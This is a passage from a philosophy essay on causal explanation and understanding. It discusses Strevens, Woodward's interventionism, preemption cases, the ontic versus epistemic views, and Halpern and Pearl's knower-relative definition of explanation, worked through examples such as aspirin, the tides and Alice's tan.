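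One of Strevens's examples is the Lotka–Volterra model of predators and prey. With *x* for the number of prey and *y* for the number of predators, it consists of two equations:

d*x*/d*t* = *ax* − *bxy*
d*y*/d*t* = *cxy* − *my*

In the Lotka–Volterra model, prey multiply at rate *a* when there are no predators, and predators die at rate *m* when there are no prey. The parameter *b* describes how fast predators catch prey, and *c* describes how much this increases the predators' numbers. The equations imply that over a full cycle the prey average *m*/*c* and the predators *a*/*b*. If fishing removes both species at the same modest rate *h*, the averages become (*m* + *h*)/*c* and (*a* − *h*)/*b*, so the prey increase and the predators decline. A biologist could use this to explain why prey became more common after fishing began without knowing whether the predators hunt with webs or teeth,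 since *b* and *c* don't specify the method.

Strevens nevertheless ranks explanations that use frameworks below ones that open every black box. He thinks full understanding may require tracing an explanation through several sciences down to physics. Potochnik objects that scientists don't behave as if this were their goal. Biologists explain things by fitness, camouflage and cooperation, and seldom try to replace these notions with physical ones. Strevens himself explains Rasputin's death by the conspirators' decision to kill him, and leaves out the means they used. Potochnik would count such explanations as fully good. Strevens sees no way to allow black boxes in the best explanations without also allowing combinations like the knee and the cat. This is a difficulty for his theory, but it isn't evidence that biologists who leave a box closed understand less than they should.

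A person can explain something through a mechanism she does not understand by treating it as a black box, but she still has to know what goes in, what comes out, and that the output depends on the input. She also needs some reason to think that the mechanism was working on this occasion. This knowledge goes beyond Davidson's idea that some law or other covers the case. For example, someone who believes that a lamp needs an intact fuse has a reason to check the fuse when the lamp goes dark, even if she cannot say what a current is.

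The explainer must also understand the terms of her explanation. Strevens (2024), in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, argues that understanding requires grasping a correct explanation, not just possessing one, and that grasping a property means being able to recognise instances of it. By this test, a fisherman who can tell predators from prey has some grasp of an explanation in those terms, even if he knows no physiology.

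### Aspirin before 1971

Imagine a woman in 1950 who has a headache, takes two aspirin tablets and feels better an hour later. She says the aspirin cured her headache. Nobody knew how aspirin worked until 1971, when the pharmacologist John Vane showed that it stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances that make nerves more sensitive to pain.

For Railton, the ideal text for her recovery contains the tablets, the prostaglandins and the relevant laws of chemistry. Her remark identifies one cause, and so rules out texts in which coffee or a nap caused the recovery, but it leaves out the mechanism. Railton's earlier paper, *A Deductive-Nomological Model of Probabilistic Explanation* (1978), considers someone who deduces bad weather from falling air pressure and a law that connects the two. Railton thought that even this deduction would "explain but poorly" without an account of how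 the pressure changes the weather. The woman's remark does no better, since she cannot even state a law.

Railton also measures information for a listener who understands every term in the ideal text. The woman has never heard of prostaglandins, so his measure shows how much a modern pharmacologist who did not know what had happened could learn from her remark, not how much she understood. Elsewhere in the 1981 paper he ties understanding to the ability, at least in principle, to produce the ideal text. By that standard she understood almost nothing, unless "in principle" is read very loosely.

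Lewis gives a more plausible verdict. Taking the tablets is part of the causal history of her recovery, and he suggested that understanding an event may simply be having information about its causal history, so that more information brings more understanding. She therefore understood her recovery to some extent, and Vane's discovery would have helped her understand it better. Even "aspirin is a painkiller" gives her a little information, much as the doctor's remark about opium did, because it implies that the drug, not the water she took it with, relieved the pain.

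In Strevens's terms, she takes it as given that aspirin acts on the body in some way that relieves pain, and within that framework the tablets made the difference. This fits the history well, because doctors and patients could explain recoveries before Vane discovered in 1971 how aspirin works.

None of this guarantees that her explanation is correct. Suppose her tablets came from a faulty batch and never dissolved, and the headache went away by itself. She would have noticed no difference and given the same explanation, but it would have been wrong. Her grounds are also weaker than they may seem because, like the patient in Woodward's example, she might have recovered without the drug. Even a large trial showing that aspirin works would not settle whether it worked for her.

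Someone who explains her pain relief by the tablets she took can leave out the chemistry, but not the claim that her recovery depended on the tablets, or roughly that the pain would have lasted longer without them. If she believed only that she took some tablets and then felt better through some process in her body, she would have only the sequence of events that Hempel contrasted with an explanation.

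## Does the objection also count against interventionism?

The woman who took aspirin in 1950 could leave out the chemistry, but she had to believe that her headache would have lasted longer without the tablets. Woodward thought that beliefs like this play the explanatory role that Hempel had given to laws. In a note to his 1986 paper, Woodward suggested that "the short circuit caused the fire" explains the fire because it gives a condition under which something else would have happened. Roughly, there would have been no fire without the short circuit. He held that quantum mechanics and general relativity explain in the same way. Knowing laws makes it easier to give such information, but he denied that people need laws to give it.

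An ordinary speaker can grasp a counterfactual of this kind. A homeowner who knows no electrical theory can understand that her house would not have caught fire without the short circuit, and she may replace the rest of the wiring as a result. The man at the desk knows that the ink would have stayed in the bottle if he had kept his knee still. Both speakers already know what Woodward thinks makes their explanations illuminating.

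But the note set aside cases in which something else would have caused the fire anyway, and Woodward's full account needs more than one simple counterfactual. The counterfactuals have to describe what would happen under interventions, and a good explanation answers a range of questions about them. A critic can therefore turn Woodward's own argument against him:

1. Only something that users can know or grasp can give them understanding.
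2. Many users cannot grasp the counterfactuals that interventionism places behind their explanations.
3. So those counterfactuals are not what gives these users understanding.

Premise 2 is false for the homeowner and the man at the desk, but it is more plausible for some other explanations that people accept without hesitation.

### A second assassin

In his 2007 review of Woodward's *Making Things Happen*, Strevens discussed a case in which an assassin shoots and kills his victim, but a backup was ready to shoot if the assassin lost his nerve. Philosophers call this preemption, in which a cause produces an effect that a backup would otherwise have produced.

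Let *A* be 1 if the assassin fires and 0 if he does not, let *B* be the same for the backup, and let *D* be 1 if the victim dies. The backup fires only if the assassin does not, and either shot is fatal:

*A* = *U*₁
*B* = 1 − *A*
*D* = *A* + *B* − *AB*

One can now compare what happened with two alternatives.

- In fact the assassin fired. So *A* = 1, *B* = 1 − 1 = 0 and *D* = 1 + 0 − 0 = 1.
- Suppose he had not fired. Replace the first equation with *A* = 0. Then *B* = 1 − 0 = 1 and *D* = 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, so the victim still dies.
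- Suppose he had not fired and the backup had also stayed quiet. Replace the first equation with *A* = 0 and the second with *B* = 0. Then *D* = 0, and the victim lives.

The simple counterfactual, that the victim would have lived if the assassin had not fired, is therefore false, even though his shot killed her. The counterfactual that identifies him as the killer holds fixed the fact that the backup did nothing. Woodward's *Causation and Manipulability*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treats a similar case of two gunmen this way. He compares the method to a test in genetics. If a second gene complex takes over whenever the first is inactive, a geneticist can keep the second switched off and see whether changing the first alters the trait. Woodward admits that the strategy does not handle every known case of preemption.

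A witness might see the assassin fire and the victim fall without knowing that there was a backup. She would be right to say that the shot killed the victim, but if asked what would have happened without it, she would wrongly say that the victim would have lived. The counterfactual that makes her explanation correct holds fixed the behaviour of the backup, a man she has never heard of. Her position looks uncomfortably like that of the man at the desk, who had never heard of the law that his explanation supposedly depended on.

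Woodward could reply that the witness grasps the true counterfactual in a less specific form, but the right form is hard to find. "If he had not fired and nothing else had killed her, she would have lived" is true, but so is the same claim about a bystander who sneezed. "If he had not fired and everything else had stayed the same" fails because "everything else" includes the bullet's flight towards the victim. The witness needs something closer to "if his bullet were taken away and no other were added, the victim would live." The corresponding claim about the sneeze is false, because the bullet would still hit the victim without it. The witness can grasp the claim about the assassin's bullet without knowing about the backup.

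Preemption therefore doesn't put the relevant counterfactual out of the witness's reach, but Woodward can't rely on the simple counterfactual from 1986, which is probably the one she would give. Her mistake also matters in practice because, although she understands what killed the victim, she doesn't understand what would have prevented the death. The victim would still have died if a bodyguard had tackled the assassin before he fired.

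### Moving the moon

Some causal claims concern changes that nobody could make. The moon's gravity causes the tides, and on Woodward's account this means that the tides would be different if an intervention changed the moon's pull. No human can carry out such an intervention, and perhaps no physically possible process would count as one. To shift the moon, something would have to pull on it, and anything massive enough to do so might also pull directly on the oceans. It would then affect the tides by a route that did not go through the moon, so it would not be an intervention.

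Woodward replies that manipulation need only be possible in principle. Newton's theory lets physicists calculate how the tides would change if the moon's pull changed and nothing else did, and for Woodward this is enough to support the claim that the moon causes the tides. A medieval sailor who blamed the tides on the moon had no such theory. He could still think that the tides would be different without the moon, but he could not have worked out how. He might have guessed, for example, that the tides would stop, when in fact the sun would still raise tides a little under half as strong as the moon's.

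Simply imagining the moon's pull taking another value, without considering processes, does not establish the direction of causation. A note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causation and Manipulability* credits Christopher Hitchcock with raising this difficulty. The equation that gives the tides from the moon's pull can be rearranged to give the moon's pull from the tides, just as one can calculate the height of a flagpole from its shadow. If an intervention only meant putting in a new value and calculating, the tides would cause the moon's pull as much as the reverse. To get the direction right, one has to know that changing the moon's pull would alter the tides, while changing the tides directly would not affect the moon's pull.

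Alexander Reutlinger and Luke Glynn have proposed replacing interventions with small miracles of the kind David Lewis used, which are local violations of the laws of nature that bring about the imagined change and nothing else. Woodward answers in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Recent Criticisms of the Interventionist Account* that it is unclear where to put the miracles unless one already has causal information. Either way, the sailor can picture a miracle that removes the moon as easily as a process that does, and he knows no more about the tides afterwards.

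In *Possibilities for interventionist explanation*, Iranzo Ribera (2023) argues, against Woodward, that interventions should be physically possible, meaning that the laws of nature must permit them given the starting conditions and surroundings. Fewer explanations would then count as causal, and more of what the account requires would be hidden from the explainer. Whether "because of the moon" was a causal explanation would depend on what the laws and conditions allow, which the sailor had no way of finding out.

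### Salt, water and running

Interventionism describes causes by means of variables, and someone has to choose them. Suppose that an hour's run burns 400 calories but also makes a runner hungry enough to eat 400 more. Let *X* be the hours she runs, *Z* the extra calories she eats and *Y* the resulting change in her energy balance:

*Z* = 400*X*
*Y* = *Z* − 400*X*

The two effects cancel, so *Y* is zero however far she runs. If she thinks only about running and her weight, she will conclude that running makes no difference. But if she also counts her meals, she can hold *Z* fixed at zero and find that each hour of running lowers *Y* by 400. Woodward deals with such cases by distinguishing total causes from direct ones. Running is a direct cause of her energy balance because changing it makes a difference when the other variables stay fixed, but it is not a total cause because no intervention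 on running alone would alter the balance.

Neither answer is wrong, but the runner needs a third variable to see that there are two questions. Woodward originally defined contributing causes, which act along some chain of direct causes, relative to a set of variables. Strevens objected in his review that this makes causation depend on one's perspective. In *Interventionism Defended*, McCain (2015) recounts Woodward's reply that *X* is a cause of *Y* without qualification if it is a contributing cause of *Y* relative to some set of variables. This works only if a cause correctly identified with fewer variables always remains a cause when more are added.

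Strevens tried to show that, under interventionism, whether something counts as a cause can depend on which variables one includes. In one of his examples, a careless experimenter tests whether bottled water causes heart disease by feeding people salty food so that they drink more of it. The salt hardens their arteries, so those who drink more water develop more heart disease. Strevens argued that if the only variables are salt, water and heart disease, feeding people salt counts as an intervention on how much water they drink, and water counts as a cause of heart disease. If one adds a variable for the state of the arteries, feeding them salt no longer counts as an intervention, and water no longer counts as a cause.

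McCain answers that salt never counted as an intervention, even with three variables. If we locked people in a room with a fixed amount of water and varied only how much salty food they ate, their rates of heart disease would change, so salt does not affect the heart only through water. This seems right, and it protects Woodward from the charge that changing the variables changes the facts. But it relies on an experiment that the careless experimenter never considered, so his ability to recognise what causes heart disease still depends on his perspective, even though the facts do not.

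Woodward's amended definition also resembles Davidson's appeal to some law or other. Woodward now holds that when one thing causes another, some set of variables will show that it does, and a speaker need not know which set. But the similarity is limited, because a speaker usually has a workable set already, whereas Davidson's speaker may know no law at all. The homeowner's explanation, for example, works well enough with two variables, whether there was a short circuit and whether there was a fire.

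Sometimes no set of variables is the right one. Hall (2006), in *Comments on Woodward, "Making Things Happen"*, gives the example of water flowing down rapids. One could divide the water into regions of space and describe each over time, but there are many ways to do this and none stands out. Since there is no true list of variables, a canoeist who says that a rock caused the wave behind it does not seem to be missing one.

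A different problem arises when nobody can say what would count as changing the variable. Woodward considers the claim that being a raven causes a bird to be black. It is unclear what it would mean to turn this very bird into a kitten or a lizard, so it is also unclear what would happen if someone did. The speaker can't access the counterfactual because it has no definite content. Woodward is sympathetic to replacing such claims with ones about the pigment-producing genes and chemical pathways, which biologists can alter. That explanation may well be clearer, but a birdwatcher could not give it.

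### Telling an intervention from a mere change

A person might know that a change in one thing was followed by a change in another without knowing whether the first change was an intervention. To know that, she has to know that the first change did not affect the outcome by another route and was not correlated with the outcome's other causes. Both are causal facts. McCain reports that Strevens saw a regress here. To learn whether a change is an intervention, one must know its other effects, and to learn those, one would need another intervention, which would also have to be checked.

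An earlier account related to Woodward's makes causal knowledge much easier to acquire. Peter Menzies and Huw Price held that one event causes another if and only if bringing about the first would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about the second. They thought people understand "bringing about" from their own experience of acting, without needing any other causal concept. On this view, a toddler who bangs a spoon to make a noise already has what she needs for causal knowledge. If accessibility were the only test, this account would do better than Woodward's.

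But an agent can freely change something and still be misled about what it causes. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Woodward imagines an experimenter who looks at the air pressure and freely decides to set a barometer's needle to match it. Storms will follow low readings even though she chose every reading, because she bases her choices on the pressure. Woodward's conditions exclude this case because they concern what caused the change, not whether it was free. Those extra conditions make his account more accurate, but an ordinary agent may not know whether they are met.

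A review of *Making Things Happen* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* raises a related problem. If Woodward is describing how people test causal claims, he can't use interventions that nobody could perform. If he is describing what causal claims mean, impossible interventions are acceptable. But he defines an intervention in causal terms, and the reviewer finds it hard to see how this avoids a vicious circle. Woodward replies that one can identify an intervention on *X* without already knowing whether *X* causes *Y*. The reviewer thinks this reply helps only if Woodward is describing how people test causal claims.

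The worry is more serious for understanding than for truth. If the man at the desk had to master the definition of an intervention before he could understand "my knee caused the stain", almost nobody would understand it. But people often follow rules they cannot state. If the ink had spilled because someone shook the whole room, the man would not count that as evidence against his knee. In doing so, he treats the shaking as something other than an intervention on his knee. Woodward is entitled to this reply, but so was Hempel, who had already made the same kind of point about a gardener who judges the area of a round bed by eye.

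### Laws behind the counterfactuals

Even where a speaker grasps the right counterfactual, something has to make it true. Stathis Psillos argued in *A Glimpse of the Secret Connexion* (2004) that Woodward's counterfactuals need laws of nature to make them true. Nobody ever performs most of the interventions they describe, so the results of actual experiments cannot make those counterfactuals true, but Psillos thought that laws could. If he is right, the homeowner's belief about the short circuit is true because of laws she does not know, and the explanation still depends on the laws that Woodward removed from it.

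Hall shows in more detail how this might work. Suppose that Suzy throws a rock at noon and a window breaks. To find out whether it would have broken without her throw, one would proceed as follows:

1. Take the complete physical state of the world at the time of the throw.
2. Change only the small region that contains Suzy, so that she stands there doing nothing.
3. Let the fundamental laws determine what happens next.
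4. See whether the window breaks.

Nobody could carry out this procedure, since nobody knows the complete physical state of the world at noon. Yet any child who saw the throw knows that the window would not have broken just then without it. So if Hall is right about what makes the counterfactual true, people can know a counterfactual while knowing next to nothing about what makes it true.

Hall adds that some questions of this kind have no answer. Many slightly different states of the world would fit the description "Suzy stands there doing nothing", and in some of them another accident breaks the window within the year. We therefore don't know whether the window would have lasted the year, and Hall remarks that this is "not because it's too hard to find out". Even an explainer who knew all the facts could not meet a demand to know every counterfactual about an event.

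In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Woodward replies to critics who want laws as the foundation. Suppose patients with some disease would be more likely to recover if doctors gave them a certain drug. He agrees that there is probably a deeper explanation in chemistry and physics, whether or not anyone has found it. But he does not accept that this explanation must be free of counterfactuals, since the chemistry may itself consist of facts about what would happen under various conditions. He thinks this demand comes from metaphysics and needs its own argument.

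Woodward seems right that the demand does not follow from scientific practice. But his reply allows that laws help make everyday counterfactuals true, even if laws themselves contain counterfactuals. His account can then avoid Hempel's problem in only one respect. The homeowner can know the counterfactual without knowing the law, whereas nobody can follow a DN argument without knowing its law.

### Partial answers

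Nancy Cartwright objected that interventionism ties the concept of a cause too closely to a single test, so that people could apply the concept only where they could carry out the test. Woodward answers that a causal claim is about what would happen under an intervention, and that people can have evidence for it without intervening. Astronomers cannot experiment on the moon, but they can have good evidence that it causes the tides. Woodward's answer separates the truth of a causal claim from the evidence for it, as his 1986 concession about laws did.

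More recently, Woodward, in *Explanation, Truth and Structural Realism*, calls it a "serious problem" for a theory of explanation if it implies that an explanation requires claims nobody can establish. He is criticizing the view that a theory explains only if it is right about what the world is made of. Nineteenth-century physicists thought that light travelled through a mechanical ether, which does not exist, but many of their equations correctly described how light behaves when it passes through glass or bounces off a mirror. Woodward holds that an explanation needs to be approximately right only about what depends on what and about the values of the quantities involved. He thinks scientists can often establish these things even when they are mistaken about what the world is made of.

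One of his examples comes close to the aspirin case. The ancient Greeks knew that willow bark could relieve pain, but they knew nothing about the substance in it that relieved the pain. To be justified in this belief, they had to be able to tell willow bark from other materials, recognise when someone had taken it, and have reason to think that nothing outside the bark caused the relief. A healer could meet the first two conditions by looking. The third is harder to meet, since pain often fades by itself, but it doesn't require any chemistry.

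The passage about a "serious problem" somewhat supports the access charge, but less than it may seem to. Woodward is writing about what scientists in general can establish, not what each person who gives an explanation knows. He also doesn't make this ability a condition on every explanation. He says one could coherently conclude that many accepted explanations may not really explain, but he objects that this would conflict with the judgement of scientists, who think that science has explained a great deal.

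The same paper allows that some explanations are better than others because they answer more questions. General relativity answers the same questions about gravity as Newton's theory, usually more accurately, and answers further ones too. We also learn more from a theory that predicts how much an outcome would change than from one that predicts only the direction. So a speaker can explain something without knowing much. The homeowner can say what would have happened without the short circuit, and an electrician can add what would have happened with a thicker cable or a faster fuse.

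This resembles Railton's view that explanations convey part of an ideal text, but it avoids one of his difficulties. On Railton's view, the number of words in the text counts as information about it, however little that number explains. That number doesn't answer any question about what the fire depended on, so on Woodward's view it explains nothing.

Partial answers still have to be true, however. "The tides would be weaker without the moon" is a rough version of the truth, but "the victim would have lived if the assassin had not fired" is false, and making it more precise would not make it true. If the witness understands the death, she does so through a different counterfactual, and Woodward has to credit her with grasping it even though she might never put it into words.

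### A dilemma about access

Critics have published parts of this objection. Strevens raised the problems of preemption and of variables. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raised the problem of circularity. The reviewer thought Woodward had "convincingly" defeated the attempt to place a hidden DN argument behind the inkwell sentence, but did not use the same argument against Woodward's own account. Jansson (2014), in *Causal Theories of Explanation and the Challenge of Explanatory Disagreement*, comes closer to the objection. She discusses Newton, who held that his law of gravity explained the planets' motions while admitting he did not know the cause of gravity. Leibniz objected that the theory gave no acceptable causal account because it let bodies act on each other across empty space.

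Jansson argues that causal accounts such as Woodward's and Strevens's make Newton's position incoherent. On these accounts, anyone unsure whether a theory like Newton's describes causes must be equally unsure whether it explains. Woodward had suggested that worries about action at a distance rested on the mistaken idea that causes must act through a continuous process. Jansson replies that people could reasonably have doubted action at a distance because of what they then knew about how causes work, without being confused about the concept of causation. She also considers the reply that Newton's theory was causal in Woodward's broad sense, since Newton would have accepted claims about what would happen if a body's mass changed. She grants that this reply is initially somewhat plausible.

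Her argument is about what Newton was willing to believe, while the access charge is about what a speaker can know. Combining her argument with Woodward's objection to Hempel leads to a dilemma. This dilemma is an inference, and neither she nor Woodward states it in the passages discussed here.

If an explanation succeeded only when the explainer had strong access to the counterfactuals behind it, meaning that she already knew them, many accepted explanations would fail. The woman with the headache did not know that she would have stayed in pain without the aspirin, and the doctor in 1965 did not know that his patient would have avoided cancer if he had never smoked. The sailor did not know what the tides would be like without the moon. Yet people would normally say that all three explained something, provided what they said was true.

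If the counterfactuals instead need only be true, whether or not the explainer can access them, these explanations succeed, but Woodward loses his best argument against Hempel. If an unknown counterfactual about a backup assassin can make the witness's explanation succeed, it is hard to see why an unknown law about knees and inkwells could not do the same for the man at the desk. Woodward would need another reason to reject hidden laws, such as Dray's point that the law might have only one known instance, or the lack of evidence that the law exists.

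Weak access seems to avoid the difficulty, because it requires only that the explainer could find out the relevant facts by available means. The witness meets this requirement, because the police might search the rooftops and find the second rifle. So does a modern sailor, who can look up the tides. Weak access also fits Woodward's remark about claims that nobody can establish, which concerns what people can find out through inquiry.

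But weak access should not be a condition for a correct explanation. If it were, "the fuse blew" would stop being a correct explanation of why the lamp went dark once the house had burned down and nobody could check. Hempel and Oppenheim required that explanations be true in order to rule out this sort of change.

Weak access is also not enough for understanding. If a sailor could look up the tides but never does, he understands them no better than his medieval predecessor. Nor does requiring weak access give us a reason to prefer counterfactuals to laws. A modern speaker can look up the mechanics of collisions as easily as a witness can ask the police about a second gunman, so a DN theorist could also require weak access, at least for laws that are in textbooks. This requirement would exclude the complete law about this knee and this inkwell if nobody could ever fill in all its conditions,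 but it would exclude many counterfactuals about particular events for the same reason.

A more promising reply is to apply different standards to correctness and understanding. An explanation can be correct because of counterfactuals that nobody knows, but a person understands an event only through counterfactuals she grasps. Woodward can accept this, but he must then let Hempel say that hidden laws matter to correctness. He still keeps an advantage in accounting for understanding. A DN argument without its law is no longer a DN argument, because its conclusion doesn't follow, whereas a single counterfactual still partly answers the question of what the outcome depended on. The man at the desk has such a partial answer, since he knows that the carpet would be clean if he had kept his knee still.

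## Must an explanation be understood by someone?

Both Hempel and Woodward can allow that hidden facts help make an explanation correct. If hidden facts do this, an explanation could be correct even if nobody ever understands it. Philosophers who study mechanisms in biology and neuroscience disagree about whether this is possible, because they disagree about what kind of thing an explanation is.

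On the ontic view, which Wesley Salmon and Carl Craver defend, an explanation is a structure in the world, such as a set of causes. Salmon thought that the sentences people call explanations only report the actual explanation, which exists whether or not anyone discovers it.

Craver (2014), in *The Ontic Account of Scientific Explanation*, starts from an ambiguity in the word "explain". A lecturer can explain the action potential, the electrical pulse that travels along a nerve cell. People also say that the flow of sodium and potassium ions across the cell's membrane explains it. But it would be odd to say that the lecturer and the ions explain it, because the ions produce the pulse rather than teach anyone about it. Craver thinks the sentence about the ions could be true even if nobody had ever known it. He grants that an accurate lecture can leave students completely confused, but he considers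 questions about how to communicate an explanation "downstream" from the question of what explains what.

William Bechtel and Cory Wright defend the epistemic view, on which an explanation is a representation, such as a sentence, a diagram or a mental model, that people use to gain knowledge. Bechtel holds that explaining is an activity of scientists, who use representations of mechanisms rather than the mechanisms themselves. Hempel's theory is one version of this view, since a DN explanation consists of sentences, but the view doesn't require laws or deductions.

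On the ontic view, the chemistry of prostaglandins already explained in 1950 why the woman who took aspirin recovered, and John Vane discovered that explanation in 1971. On the epistemic view, the chemistry caused her recovery but did not explain it until someone could describe that chemistry.

### A text that nobody can follow

A harder case is a true description that nobody can grasp. Suppose a computer prints an accurate account of why a storm formed, and it runs to a million pages. A record of every calculation in a neural network would be similar. For Craver, the printout describes an explanation that exists independently of it, so it doesn't matter that nobody can read it. On the epistemic view, the printout may or may not count as an explanation, depending on whether a representation must produce understanding or only be capable of producing it.

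Braverman, Clevenger and colleagues, in *Intelligibility is Necessary for Scientific Explanation, but Accuracy May Not Be*, favour the weaker requirement that an explanation must be able to make an event intelligible to someone, even if it never does. Similarly, a liquid that never meets any salt can still be a solvent of salt, as long as it could dissolve it.

They also tested whether people use the word this way. After excluding people who had taken part before, they had responses from 259 online workers in the United States. Each worker read three short stories about scientists studying the origins of life, colour experience or gamma-ray bursts, then rated from −3 to 3 how far they agreed that a text or computer simulation in the story was an explanation. Workers who had taken fewer than five college science courses gave an average of 1.29 to an accurate text that specialists could understand,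 and −0.71 to a text too complex for anyone. Those with more training gave 0.77 and −0.73, a difference that just missed the researchers' strict threshold for significance. But they gave −1.1 to a text about properties that nobody could conceive of, significantly lower than the 0.77 they gave the text specialists could understand.

These results give some support to the claim about how people use the word. However, the better-trained group also did not rate a text that later proved false significantly lower than an accurate one. Few would infer from this that a false explanation can be correct, so people's willingness to call something an explanation is a poor guide to whether it is correct.

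### Two kinds of constraint

Phyllis Illari proposed that philosophers should argue less about what explanations are and more about what makes them good. In her view, a good explanation of how a mechanism works describes the parts and activities that really produce the outcome (ontic constraints), in a way that scientists can understand, work with and pass on to others (epistemic constraints).

It is easy for an explanation to be true or informative without being both. A parent who tells a toddler that mummy is getting fat because there is a baby in her tummy says two false things, but the child still learns something. A researcher who points at something in the laboratory and says "it's that thing that's doing it" may be right but conveys very little.

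Craver thinks that ontic constraints are more fundamental, partly because a model can lead people to expect an event without explaining it. Illari answers that the argument works equally well in reverse, since someone can identify the causes of an event without making it intelligible to anybody. The two sides disagree about whether explanation is mainly for describing the world or mainly for understanding it, and the constraints cannot be ranked until that is decided.

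Under Illari's proposal, the million-page printout is a correct explanation but not a good one. This seems sensible, and it fits the distinction between an explanation being correct and someone understanding it.

### The event reported in *The Times*

Wright and van Eck (2018), in *Ontic Explanation Is either Ontic or Explanatory, but Not Both*, deny that there is any middle ground. They argue that only a representation can be accurate or inaccurate, so anyone who talks about ontic constraints on explanations concedes that explanations are representations.

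They also think that sentences such as "the hurricane explains the loss of life" are figures of speech. People say that a key opens a door, although it opens nothing until someone uses it. In the same way, a cause explains nothing until someone cites it. They support this with an argument from the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben:

- The hurricane explains the loss of life.
- The hurricane is the event reported in *The Times* on Tuesday.
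- So the event reported in *The Times* on Tuesday explains the loss of life.

The conclusion sounds false because nobody learns why people died from being told that a newspaper reported the event. But if "explains" stood for a relation between two events, that relation would hold however one described them. Wright and van Eck conclude that "explains" doesn't stand for such a relation, and that the first sentence isn't literally true.

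Sheredos (2019), in *Re-re-reconciling the epistemic and ontic views of explanation*, replies that defenders of the ontic view can accept the conclusion. The event in the newspaper did cause the deaths, and on their view it explains them however it is described. The conclusion sounds false only to someone who already assumes that an explanation must inform somebody. Sheredos seems right about this, since on Davidson's view causal claims also stay true under unhelpful descriptions.

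Wright and van Eck also argue that the ontic view has trouble with generality. Only particular events and things cause anything, they say, so an ontic explanation can cover one patient's heart disease but not heart disease in general, which is what medical researchers mostly want to explain. Sheredos agrees that the ontic view has trouble with general explanations, but he denies that scientists want only those. He suggests using the ontic view to explain why this neuron fired and the epistemic view to explain why neurons of this kind typically fire. The argument from generality doesn't apply to the ruined carpet, the assassination or the headache, because each is a single event.

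Sheredos answers the supposed concession by saying that ontic constraints could simply require representations to match ontic explanations. He would let each side use the word "explanation" as it likes and then see which use helps make sense of scientific practice. Hochstein, in *Dimensions of explanation*, instead treats communication, representation and the structure of the world as three dimensions that every scientific explanation has.

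This dispute matters little to the question of access. Both sides can agree that prostaglandins affected the woman's headache before anyone had heard of them, and that a correct description of her recovery must fit this fact. They disagree about whether to call the chemistry or the description an "explanation". It is simpler to call the chemistry a cause and the description an explanation, since only a description can be true, well supported or understood.

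### Explanation relative to a knower

If explanations are descriptions that people use, a theory can include the user in its definition. Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, do this with structural causal models. They represent what a person knows by the set of situations she considers possible, where a situation is a causal model together with values for its background factors. In the basic version she knows the model's equations and is unsure only about the background factors. A fact then explains an outcome, relative to her, if four conditions hold:

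1. The outcome occurs in every situation she considers possible.
2. In each of these situations where the fact is true, it is a sufficient cause of the outcome.
3. No smaller part of the fact meets condition 2.
4. The fact is true in some of the situations she considers possible and false in others.

So she must be certain that the outcome occurred. A fact is a "sufficient cause" if, roughly, changing it would have prevented the outcome, with some other variables held at chosen values if necessary, as in the case of the two assassins. A sufficient cause can include irrelevant facts. If an arsonist dropped a match and sneezed, the two together are a sufficient cause of the fire, but the explanation must leave out the sneeze because it can't contain a smaller sufficient cause. Finally, the explanation must tell her something she didn't know but hadn't ruled out.

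The lamp lights only if its fuse is intact and its switch is on. Someone who sees only that it is dark considers three situations possible: the switch is off, the fuse has blown, or both. Relative to her, "the fuse has blown" meets all four conditions. If she can also see that the switch is on, she can work out that the fuse has blown, and then nothing counts as an explanation for her. Halpern and Pearl accept this kind of result. When people discover a fact and say "that explains it", they mean it explains the outcome relative to what they knew before.

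The definition doesn't require an explanation to be true. If the switch is off and the fuse is intact, "the fuse has blown" still explains the darkness relative to someone who has checked neither. Halpern and Pearl point out that one could easily add that requirement.

In their general version, the person may also be unsure which causal model is right, so an explanation includes causal information as well as a fact. They apply this to Scriven's example of paresis. For someone who doesn't know how the disease arises, the explanation is that the patient had syphilis, together with a description of how syphilis can lead to paresis. Someone who knows the model can infer the syphilis from the paresis and needs no explanation.

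### Alice's tan

Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, test the definition on an everyday conversation. Alice comes back from a work trip with a tan. When her friend Bob asks why she is so tanned, she answers that she was just in Rome. Let *A* be 1 if she was in Rome, *B* be 1 if it was sunny there, *C* be 1 if she went to a tanning salon and *E* be 1 if she is tanned. Each is 0 otherwise. Either a salon or a stay in a sunny Rome would give her a tan, so

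*E* = *AB* + *C* − *ABC*.

Bob knows this equation and can see the tan. To put probabilities on the example, suppose that before he saw her he gave Alice a 50% chance of having been in Rome, Rome an 80% chance of sun and a visit to a salon a 10% chance, all independently. A tan then had a probability of 0.46. Five combinations could have produced it:

| In Rome? | Sunny in Rome? | Salon? | Probability, given the tan | Did being in Rome cause the tan? |
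|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | 78% | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 9% | Yes, as did the salon |
| No | Yes | Yes | 9% | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | 2% | No |
| No | No | Yes | 2% | No |

The trouble comes from the possibility that Alice went to Rome, it rained, and she got her tan at a salon. Since Bob can't rule this out, being in Rome is not a cause in every situation where it is true, so by Halpern and Pearl's definition it doesn't explain the tan to him. Alice would have to say that she was in Rome and that it was sunny. Halpern and Pearl discuss almost the same case, with a holiday in the Canary Islands, and call the shorter answer a partial explanation. They measure its goodness by the probability that the fact is a cause, given that it is true. For Bob this is

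(0.36 + 0.04) / (0.36 + 0.04 + 0.01) ≈ 0.98.

Suppose Bob is certain that Rome was sunny. That rules out the two rainy combinations, and "I was in Rome" becomes a complete explanation. If he knows instead that it rained all week, only the rainy combinations are left. In both of them, Alice went to a salon and Rome did not cause the tan, so her answer explains nothing to him. Whether the same answer is an explanation therefore depends on what the listener already knows.

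But the listener who is certain of the sunshine may be mistaken. If it rained and Alice got her tan at a salon, he would still have a complete explanation by this definition, although Rome had nothing to do with her tan. Halpern and Pearl mention a further requirement that would rule this out, which is that the listener must consider the actual situation possible. Being in Rome would then have to be a cause in the actual situation too, and it was not. Requiring only that the explanation be true would not rule it out, because Alice was in Rome. With Halpern and Pearl's requirement added, whether an explanation is correct depends on a fact about the world, even though the rest of the definition concerns the listener.

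### Too many conditions

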